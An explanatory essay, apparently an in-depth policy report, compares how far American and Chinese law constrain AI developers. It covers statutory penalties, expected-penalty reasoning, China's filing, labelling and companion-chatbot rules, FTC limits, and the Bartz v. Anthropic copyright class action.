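# Does National Law Bind AI Developers? Enforcement Against American and Chinese AI Companies Under Data and Content Rules

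## What it means for a law to bind an AI company

Most companies that build leading AI models are based in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are subject to American law, while Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are subject to Chinese law. Both countries regulate how companies collect personal data, use copyrighted work, handle harmful content and treat children, and China also has national rules specifically for AI services. Observers disagree about whether these rules constrain the companies. Some think Chinese law constrains them more, some think American law does, and others suspect that both governments are lenient with the companies they want to succeed.

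Reading the statutes will not settle the disagreement. A legislature can forbid a practice without providing a fine for a first breach, roughly as the US Congress did in the country's main consumer protection law. A regulator can have the power to impose a large fine for years and never use it. Companies may also ignore a rule that interferes too much with their business. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contains a Chinese safety standard under which developers should keep copyrighted works out of their training data unless they have explicit permission. The translators' introduction calls it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given "the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry.

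Home-country law means the law of the state where a company has its headquarters and most of its staff and assets. Location matters because a court can far more easily freeze a bank account or summon a manager at home than abroad. A developer is a company that trains an AI model. A deployer builds a product on a model that another company trained, such as a companion app that runs on a rented chatbot model. Many developers also run their own products.

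Deployers are numerous, often small and easy to punish. A regulator could penalise fifty of them without penalising any company that trains a leading model. But the law does not always divide companies into developers and deployers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to "providers", meaning anyone who uses the technology to offer a service to the public, including through a programming interface. Companies that build or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt, so the rules cover a deployer with a public app but not a developer that keeps its model in-house.

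### Four tests

A rule binds in practice when breaking it brings a likely and costly consequence, or when companies change what they do because of it. That gives four things to look for:

1. **Whom does enforcement reach?** Penalties against developers count for more than penalties against small deployers. The stage of a case matters too. An allegation, an investigation, a demand for documents, a settlement and a final judgment are different things, and only a final judgment establishes that a company broke the law.
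2. **What does it cost them?** The amount means little until one sets it beside what the company gained and how likely punishment was.
3. **Do products change?** A company may withdraw a feature, add an age check or stop collecting some data because it fears the law, even if nobody has ever fined it.
4. **Does enforcement hold when it conflicts with economic policy?** Both governments want their AI industries to grow. A regulator that backs off whenever growth is at stake leaves the most important companies unbound. The name for a regulator's choice not to use a power it has is forbearance.

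Penalties are hard to count. In a memo on its powers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, explains that its investigations are generally non-public until it issues a complaint (FTC, 2025). An investigation that ends without a complaint may therefore leave no public record. Chinese law, by contrast, requires regulators to enter violations in credit records and publicise them. A short list of penalties is also ambiguous, because companies may be obeying the rule or the regulator may not be enforcing it. Changes in companies' products help distinguish the two.

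Both governments have put the conflict between enforcement and economic policy in writing. The Chinese measures of 2023 commit the state to "tolerant and cautious" supervision and to equal emphasis on development and security. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". One result, described in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), came in December 2025, when the FTC set aside an order that had barred Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. The commissioners cited the burden on innovation, but they also concluded that the original complaint did not describe a violation of the law, so the case is not a clear example of a regulator choosing not to enforce it.

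### When breaking a rule pays

A simple way to think about deterrence is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost.

Suppose a developer can gain $20 million by using data that the law forbids it to use. The fine is $50 million, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator will catch and punish the company. The expected penalty is 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million, so the company expects to come out $15 million ahead by breaking the law. The expected penalty would exceed the $20 million gain if the chance of punishment rose above 40%, or if the chance stayed at 10% and the fine rose above $200 million.

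The fine in this example is two and a half times the gain and still fails to deter. The FTC's *Notices of Penalty Offenses* (2021) argues that civil penalties make harming consumers unprofitable because they can exceed what the wrongdoer earned. This is true only when punishment is likely enough. If the company also had to give up the gain, it would lose $70 million when punished, but at a 10% chance of punishment the expected penalty would rise only to $7 million.

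The formula leaves out at least three things that managers care about, of which reputation is the hardest to price. A bank or hospital may drop a supplier over a privacy scandal without waiting for a judgment.

A law can also bind a company by making its managers personally liable. Shareholders bear a corporate fine, but a manager cannot pass on a prison sentence or a ban from running companies. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, report that the founder of Alien Chat, a Chinese AI service, faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content the service generated.

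A regulator can also threaten a company's right to operate. Suppose the example also includes a 1% chance that the regulator permanently closes a service worth $2 billion. That risk has an expected cost of $20 million, four times that of the fine, and makes the violation unprofitable. The size of a country's fines can therefore be a poor guide to how much its companies fear the regulator. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, Chinese authorities can also issue warnings, suspend services or business licences, block services and blacklist companies.

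### The Chinese rulebook

China has no single AI law. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists seven sets of AI rules, one still a draft, that supplement older and more general statutes. Four texts matter most for the comparison with the United States. The main regulator for all four is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, personal data and public AI services.

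The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and the current version took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "network operators", a term broad enough to include any online AI service. Operators must secure their systems and stop the spread of content that the law prohibits. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) lists the penalties for content failures. Regulators may impose fines starting at 50,000 yuan. Fines can reach 2 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious, and 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are exceptionally severe. At that top level, the regulator must also suspend the business, close the site or app, or revoke a licence.

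The top fine for security failures is also 10 million yuan. The earlier maximum for operators of critical infrastructure was 1 million yuan (Library of Congress, 2026). Article 73 of the law requires a lighter penalty, or none, where China's general law on administrative penalties calls for it.

Misuse of personal data mostly falls under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* distinguishes ordinary cases from grave ones. In an ordinary case, the regulator orders a correction, confiscates unlawful income and can suspend the app. It fines the company only if the company refuses to correct the problem, up to a maximum of 1 million yuan. In a grave case, the maximum fine is 50 million yuan (about $7.4 million) or 5% of annual revenue, which Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy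 2025* (2025) specifies as the previous year's turnover. Regulators can then also fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each and bar them from senior posts for a time. People whose data a company has misused can claim compensation, and the company must prove it was not at fault.

Because this fine is a percentage of revenue, it is the only Chinese fine that grows with the company. For a developer with $8 billion in revenue, 5% is $400 million, and a 5% chance of paying that would cancel the $20 million gain in the example above. The top fine under the Cybersecurity Law would not cancel that gain even if it were certain.

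The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, contain the duties closest to a developer's daily work. Training data must come from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property, and any personal information in it needs consent or another legal basis. Providers of services that are open to the public and could sway opinion must also complete a filing with the CAC, which includes a security assessment. The measures set no fines of their own, so regulators have to use the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can only warn the company, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

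The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, work the same way. They require visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file data. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) refers only to other laws and regulations for penalties. The penalty for a missing label therefore depends on which other law the regulator decides the company has broken.

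### The American rulebook

The United States has no general federal privacy law. House Republicans introduced a bill to create one in April 2026, and it is waiting in committee (LegiScan, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). By September, experts said its chances of passing that year were very poor (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). The bill is disputed partly because it would override state privacy laws. Competition with China is also part of the dispute. At a June hearing, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said, "We're competing with China to innovate" (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026).

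An American developer therefore faces a mixture of older and narrower laws. The broadest is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every kind of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. These definitions apply to AI developers even though they don't mention AI.

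The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. Copyright owners enforce their rights through private lawsuits, in which they can seek statutory damages, sums set by law that don't require proof of actual loss. State laws cover much of what federal law does not. The law firm Wiley, in *SECURE Data Act* (2026), counted 21 comprehensive state privacy laws in April 2026, and every state also has a consumer protection statute. The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, usually enforces these laws.

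The table gives the highest penalties in each law. The dollar figures for China use CSET's exchange rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The federal civil penalty comes from eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Agencies normally raise such amounts every year, but OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* kept the 2025 amounts in place because a lapse in government funding left a gap in the inflation data. The copyright figure comes from Section 504 of the Copyright Act. The table uses California to represent the states, whose maximums differ.

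| Law | Main enforcers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Cybersecurity Law (security and content duties) | CAC, telecoms regulators, police | 10 million yuan ($1.5 million); 1 million yuan for a responsible manager; for content failures, also closure or loss of licence |
| Personal Information Protection Law | CAC and other agencies; prosecutors and consumer groups can sue | 50 million yuan ($7.4 million) or 5% of the previous year's revenue; 1 million yuan and a management ban for individuals; loss of licence |
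| Generative AI measures (2023) | CAC and other ministries | No fine of their own; suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| Labelling measures (2025) | CAC, telecoms and broadcasting regulators, police | No penalty of their own; penalties under other laws |
| **United States** | | |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | FTC | Usually no fine for a first offence; $53,088 per violation of an FTC order or rule |
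| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | FTC, state attorneys general | $53,088 per violation in an FTC case |
| Copyright Act | Copyright owners, through the courts | $150,000 in statutory damages per work for wilful infringement; or actual losses plus the infringer's profits, with no cap |
| State consumer and privacy laws | State attorneys general; in California also a privacy agency | Varies; California's privacy act set $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional or involving a child under 16, and the state adjusts both for inflation |

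Most of the Chinese maximums in the table cap the penalty for a whole case, while the American ones apply to each violation or infringed work. Twenty-eight violations at $53,088 each, or ten wilfully infringed works at the copyright maximum, come to more than the top fine under the Cybersecurity Law. For a product that millions of people use, the theoretical American total can be enormous, but a court still has to decide what counts as one violation and how much of the maximum to impose.

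### Why the FTC usually cannot fine a first offence

A developer that trains its models on users' private chats after promising not to has plainly engaged in deception under Section 5. The FTC can send the company a civil investigative demand, which compels it to provide documents or testimony before the agency has decided whether to sue. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint.

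The company can settle without admitting liability by accepting a consent order, which sets binding duties for the future. Or it can fight the case before an administrative law judge, then the commissioners, and then a federal appeals court. If it loses, it is usually ordered to stop. If it breaks that order, the FTC can seek a fine, but must ask a federal court to impose it. *What can you buy for $51,744*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, likewise tells advertisers that the agency can't normally get civil penalties just because an advertisement was unfair or deceptive, but it can if the advertiser broke an FTC rule or consent order.

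The FTC's memo describes two other routes to a fine. In the first, the agency writes a rule that defines a specific practice as unfair or deceptive. It can then seek penalties for a first violation from anyone who knew or should have known that the rule banned the practice. But to write such a rule, the FTC needs evidence that the practice is widespread, and it must hold hearings at which interested parties can cross-examine witnesses. The second route relies on an earlier case against a different company. If the FTC fully litigated that case and won a final order, rather than settling, it can seek penalties from anyone who later does the same thing with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. This route is poorly suited to new AI practices, because the FTC must first litigate a case about the same practice to the end.

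Until 2021 the FTC could avoid much of this by going straight to federal court and asking a judge to make companies give up their gains or refund their customers. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. As Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains, the agency must now obtain a cease-and-desist order through its own proceedings before it can sue for consumers' money. It must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies still agree to pay in some settlements. DiResta describes a proposed order under which a media conglomerate would pay $880,000 over claims that its advertising service listened to people's conversations.

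The statutory fine for a first offence under the general ban is usually zero, so a higher chance of getting caught adds nothing to the expected fine. The company still faces the cost of the investigation, bad publicity and the order itself, which can force it to drop a product.

A violation of the federal children's privacy law counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek $53,088 per violation for a first offence. Copyright owners do not have to wait for a second offence either, nor do state attorneys general under many state laws, although some state privacy laws give a company time to fix the problem before the state can sue.

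## The view that Chinese law binds more tightly

The case that Chinese law binds more tightly rests mainly on when regulators get involved. A Chinese developer must usually complete a filing with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the public in China, while an American developer can launch one first and deal with regulators later. A company can treat fines as a cost of business, but it earns nothing from a service it isn't allowed to launch.

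Even a delay can cost as much as a large fine. If a developer expects a chatbot to earn $200 million a year and the regulator takes three months longer than planned, the company loses about $50 million. That equals the fine in the earlier example, but the fine had only a 10% chance of being imposed, while every company that has to wait loses money from the delay.

### What its holders claim

The fullest version of the argument comes from Matt Sheehan's *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that China has had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years. The heaviest burden is testing before release. When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, some companies waited several months for regulators' approval. Others gave up on generative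 AI because of the requirements and turned to industrial uses of AI.

Sheehan compares Chinese rules only with what Washington was proposing, such as President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models thirty days before release. The comparison leaves out American copyright suits and the work of state attorneys general. Sheehan's main point is that heavy regulation did not stop Chinese companies from largely catching up with American ones. A sceptic could take their progress as a sign that the rules are not so heavy.

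宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*, interviewed Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, about new rules for human-like chatbots. Xue said that companies able to meet the state's requirements can offer the service, while those that cannot may hold it back.

Chinese officials present the system differently. The CAC's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), describes the procedure as a way to promote innovation and orderly use. A CAC official gave much the same purpose for the chatbot rules, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). Neither statement compares China with the United States.

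### How filing works

"Filing" translates the Chinese word *beian*, which ordinarily means putting something on record. Sheehan describes companies waiting for approval, which is closer to licensing than to notification.

The duty applies to services open to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that offers its own model must complete the full filing. If an app only calls a model that has already been filed, for example through a programming interface, its operator completes a lighter registration with the local cyberspace office instead. Yin and colleagues explain that generative products also need a separate algorithm filing with the central CAC.

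Before applying, the company has to assess its own service. The detailed tests are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

The company samples each source of training data, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must leave that source out. It samples again after collection and then filters everything it keeps. For each type of data, such as text or images, assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also check at least a tenth of the data with software, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

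The company must also be able to show where its data came from. It needs contracts for data it bought, licences for open datasets and collection records for what it gathered itself. It may not use web pages whose owners have blocked automated collection. If it trains on users' conversations, it should have records of their permission.

To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, from inciting subversion to leaking trade secrets, and updates it at least monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions for a manual test and at least 1,000 for an automated one. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Under the standard, assessors judge the model's own output, before any outside filter changes it.

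A developer could pass that test with a model that refuses every sensitive question, so the standard measures refusals separately. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, which allows up to 15 mistakes in each sample of 300.

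These thresholds differ in status. The 90% rule is in the main text, but the refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* classes the whole document as a recommended standard. But the document's introduction says that it supports filing and registration, so an applicant has good reason to treat it as mandatory.

The company then applies through its local cyberspace office and completes the filing at the national CAC. Once the service is live, it must display the model's name and filing or registration number.

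By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered locally. There were 748 filed services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so almost 500 more completed the filing in ten months. These figures count services, not developers, and one company can file several. Foreign companies also file. Apple Intelligence completed a filing in November to cover Apple's tablets and laptops, according to a headline on 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

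The system is weaker on updates. The standard requires another safety assessment after an important update, but the company conducts it itself. The standard's definitions do not explain which updates count as important. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, although developers revise their models far more often than that. Some new versions may have been among the new filings, but many updates probably reach users without another review by the CAC.

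### Labels and app stores

The labelling measures add a check when content is distributed. A visible label is text, sound or a graphic that users can easily notice. DLA Piper lists the main cases that require one: simulated human conversation, synthetic voices that substantially alter a person's characteristics, AI-made or altered faces, and immersive scenes. 解 and colleagues explain that a hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

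App stores must enforce part of the labeling rules. When a store reviews an app, it must ask whether the app generates AI content and whether its labels are complete. This raises the expected penalty for breaking the rules, because a regulator may never notice one small app, but the store examines every app before listing it. The store also has a reason to be careful, since it has its own legal duty. Platforms that distribute content must also restrict unlabeled material.

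An app store can check whether an app adds labels, but not whether the developer had permission to use its training data.

### The rules on human-like chatbots

China's newest rules govern how a chatbot treats its users as well as what it produces. The CAC and four other agencies published them on April 10, 2026, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, and they took effect on July 15. They cover services, typically AI companions, that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, study aids and work assistants fall outside the rules if they don't offer that kind of interaction, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

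Article 8 of the rules contains seven prohibitions. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative (张 and 蔡, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). They may not flatter users to the point of dependence or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. The article also bans content that encourages self-harm or endangers national security.

The provider must also check users' ages when they register or switch on the feature. It must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and show pop-up reminders if they seem to be growing dependent. If a user states a clear intention of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

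These services also require their own security assessment. A provider must send a report to its provincial cyberspace office when it launches such a service or adds human-like features to an existing one, and again after a major technical change or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) expected the draft rules to bring "significant new compliance burdens". Large companies seem to have agreed, since ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao had all dropped user-made chatbot characters by the day the rules took effect. Xue attributed this to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the limits. People disagree about what counts as "emotional" interaction, so withdrawing the whole feature was safer than guessing. A vague rule can therefore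 bind more tightly than a precise one, at least for companies with other products to sell.

### Regulatory talks and personal liability

In a regulatory talk (*yuetan*), a Chinese regulator summons a company's managers and tells them what to correct. When officials find a significant risk, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both let them call in a company's legal representative or main manager without a court order or a finding that the company broke the law. The managers know that the same authority can open a penalty case or suspend the app, and they may also worry about the company's next filing.

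Talks take fewer resources than formal cases, so a regulator can hold many more of them. On this view, they explain how Chinese law can constrain companies without many large fines. But a talk is a form of leniency if officials summon the managers of a large developer over conduct for which they would fine a small one. Regulators don't publicise every talk, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

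Both statutes also let regulators punish managers personally, which matters because a manager who breaks the law to launch a product early may earn a bonus or promotion. The privacy law's ban from senior posts is probably a stronger deterrent than a personal fine. For a manager who earns 3 million yuan a year and has a 10% chance of punishment, the maximum fine of 1 million yuan has an expected cost of 100,000 yuan, or less than two weeks' pay. A three-year ban has an expected cost of 900,000 yuan if the manager can't find other well-paid work. These penalties deter managers only if they believe regulators will use them against people at leading companies.

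### What falls outside the filing system

A developer that uses its model only in-house does not have to file. Article 2 of the human-like chatbot rules likewise limits them to services for the public in China, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* concluded from the draft that the rules did not cover products aimed at users abroad. So a company that sells only overseas can largely avoid the approval process.

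Defenders of the view can reply that few leading developers would want to use this exit because the home market is too valuable. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) puts the registered users of the city's leading models at 1.439 billion, a total that must count many people more than once. Other laws also still apply. A developer that collects personal data in China has to follow the privacy law even if it never launches a chatbot.

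That reply works better for products than for training. For training data, the system is closer to an audit than a permit, because a developer applies after it has gathered the data and trained the model. The assessment covers samples and records, so a company that kept poor records, or tidied them up, may have little trouble.

The rules apply less clearly to open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values learned in training so that anyone can download and run the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both released such models. The national standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." Putting a file online for download does not clearly fit that definition, although the "etc." gives regulators some room to include it. If another company builds a public chatbot on the downloaded model, that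 company is plainly a provider.

The gap may be smaller in practice. A developer that releases weights often also runs a chatbot in China, which it has to file for. Because the standard tests the model's unfiltered answers, the developer has to train some of the required behaviour into the model, and that behaviour remains if it publishes the same weights. But anyone who downloads the model can try to train the behaviour out, and the developer could publish a different version from the one it tested.

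### Political control and users' rights

Critics object that the system protects the Communist Party's control of information more than it protects users. Sheehan, who stresses how demanding the rules are, agrees that the primary goal of the 2023 measures was to keep public AI models within China's controls on online content.

The composition of the question bank gives some support to the critics. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each type of risk:

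| Risk group | Types of risk | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
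| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so in a bank of 2,000 the company can choose the topics of the other 870. If it adds none about other people's rights, that group makes up 7% of the bank. A model could then fail every question in the group, including those on privacy and reputation, and still normally reach the 90% pass mark. A model that failed every question in the first group could not reach it, because that group makes up at least 20% of a bank that size. The set of questions a model must refuse has to cover the first two groups but need not cover privacy or intellectual property.

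The table also shows that "political control" is too simple a description. Discrimination has the largest minimum of any group, and the first group includes terrorism and pornography, which many governments restrict.

Outside the question bank, the standard gives users more protection. Assessors check at least 4,000 items of training data for personal information, and every item that contains any must have the person's consent or another legal basis. Users must also have a convenient way to stop a company from training on what they type, such as an option no more than four clicks away. These rules are strict on paper, but a developer that trains on huge numbers of web pages would find it very hard to show a legal basis for every name and address in them. CSET's translators doubted that requirements of this kind could be enforced.

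Another reply is that a rule can bind a company whatever the rule's purpose. A company that spends months preparing for a censorship test is constrained, even if the test is objectionable. Sheehan adds that since about 2024 the government has widened its aims to include labelling, psychological harm and job losses. The chatbot rules reflect this change, since most of their duties protect the user. The argument that Chinese law binds more tightly is therefore strongest for political content and has become stronger for the protection of children. Strict wording alone cannot establish it for privacy and copyright in training data.

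### How selective is the approval process?

A permit constrains companies only if some fail to get it or change their products to get it. The CAC's latest notice reports 1,245 completed filings but not how many applications regulators rejected or companies abandoned. Without those figures, the total could reflect either a demanding test that made the services safer or one that almost every applicant passes.

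Passing may have become easier. Sheehan says that the long waits were a problem of the early period and that regulators' experience has since made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". Local governments also have an interest in high numbers of filings, and Beijing's announcement presents its 200-plus filed models, 30% of the national total, as an achievement. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard their models are tested against. The CAC had already softened the 2023 measures between the draft and the final version.

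None of this proves that the test is weak. Developers know which requirements are technically possible, and regulators who have reviewed hundreds of models should work faster than they did in 2023. A strict test could also have a high pass rate if companies prepared carefully or did not apply when they expected to fail.

Services that skip filing and registration are a more direct problem. A CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 unlawful AI products in its first phase, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. Some of the 14,000 may not have needed to file, or may have filed and later broken another rule. Even so, many companies seem to launch their products before dealing with the regulator, much as they would in the United States. Their incentive to comply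 still depends on how likely they are to be caught and how severely they would be punished.

Chinese experts also think that approval needs stronger enforcement behind it. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told *Legal Daily* (2026) that the cost of violations should rise, and that companion robots still need more detailed standards and better enforcement. Fan Kefeng is deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is listed first among the filing standard's drafters. When the chatbot rules took effect, Fan said in *Economic Information Daily* (2026) that the government still had to work out supervision in more detail. Xue pointed out that companion chatbots talk with users one to one and in private, which makes it hard for a regulator to see what happens after the launch.

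## The view that American law binds more tightly

The argument that American law binds more tightly rests on lawsuits. An American developer can usually launch a chatbot without permission, but copyright owners, injured users and fifty state attorneys general can then sue it without the federal government's approval. On this view, a Chinese developer on good terms with the CAC and its superiors has little else to fear, while an American one can lose more than a billion dollars despite having the president's support.

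### Who makes the argument

Plaintiffs' lawyers express this view most confidently. Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic* quotes Rachel Geman, one of the lawyers who won $1.5 billion from Anthropic for authors and publishers, as saying "This is just the start". The lawyers in that case have a financial interest in more like it, since the court awarded them about $101.6 million in fees.

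People who think the United States can do without an AI statute also argue that existing law already covers AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long held that courts, product liability and consumer protection law already provide remedies for harm from AI. Lina Khan, who favoured far more regulation than Thierer, said as chair of the FTC in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

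Liability scholars tend to be less satisfied with existing law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that lawsuits could give developers a strong reason to take care, but only if courts expanded liability. A company pays only for harm that somebody can prove, and it can't pay more than it owns, so ordinary damages do too little to deter the worst risks.

These arguments are mostly about American law alone. The conclusion that law binds more tightly in America than in China also depends on the premise that Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership and are therefore unlikely to ruin a company that the leadership wants to succeed.

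### Pirated books and internal messages

The best evidence for the view is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit three authors filed in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out the facts. In early 2021, Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021, he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022, the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It later bought millions of print books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

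Much of this came out through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can penalise a party that refuses. Three authors therefore got much the same access to a developer's files as the FTC gets from a civil investigative demand.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) reports that when PiLiMi became available, Mann told coworkers it was "just in time!" and one replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate library that PiLiMi had copied. Another document described Anthropic as "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but the company kept the files.

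Messages like these can make a case more expensive, because a jury can infer from them that the company infringed wilfully. Wilful infringement raises the usual limit on statutory damages from $30,000 per work to $150,000. Withholding documents can also hurt a company's case. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of the books in its training data and then took it back. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against the company, which had the burden of proving its defence.

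Discovery can also include users' conversations with a product. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York copyright cases against OpenAI ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

### Training was fair use, piracy was not

Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Alsup applied these factors separately to each of Anthropic's uses of the books.

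Alsup ruled that training was fair use. The models learned statistical relationships between fragments of text in order to write something new, which he called transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors had not alleged that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said they would have "a different case" if it did. Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced the paper one.

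Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept the books as a permanent collection, including ones it had decided never to use for training. He rejected the idea that a later lawful use could excuse the whole collection, and wrote that there was "no carveout" from the Copyright Act for AI companies.

Under this ruling, a developer may buy a used copy of a book and train on it without the author's consent or any further payment.

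### From three authors to half a million books

Three authors sued Anthropic over nine books. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would have been $1.35 million, too little to threaten the company. The case became dangerous when Alsup certified it as a class action.

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. The judge must first find that the members' claims have enough in common and that one case would work better than thousands. The result binds every member who does not opt out. White & Case's *The Sleeping Bear of AI Litigation Is Starting to Wake Up* (2025) notes that American courts had long been sceptical of class actions over intellectual property. Anthropic's lawyers argued that a class was unnecessary because statutory damages already make individual suits worthwhile, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic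 for copyright infringement*.

Alsup certified a class in July 2025, but only for books from LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic had downloaded those collections with catalogues whose book numbers could be matched to copyright registrations. The class excluded owners whose books were unregistered or registered too late. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the seven million copies Anthropic took, many of which were duplicates.

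| Damages per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,000 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum without wilfulness) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion |

Estimates were even higher before the list existed. Authors Alliance (2025), a group of authors that favours broad fair use, multiplied seven million books by $150,000, which comes to more than $1 trillion, and quoted a law professor's phrase "business-ending liability". Anthropic had raised $15 billion by then and expected no more than $5 billion in revenue that year, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification*.

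A company that loses at trial normally has to post a bond to delay payment while it appeals. Anthropic's finance chief thought the company was "very unlikely" to get one for the full amount. Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025) reports the class's reply that an agreement to cap the bond at $5 billion undercut this claim. In its *Motion to Stay* (2025), Anthropic also objected that Alsup intended to hold the trial in just four months.

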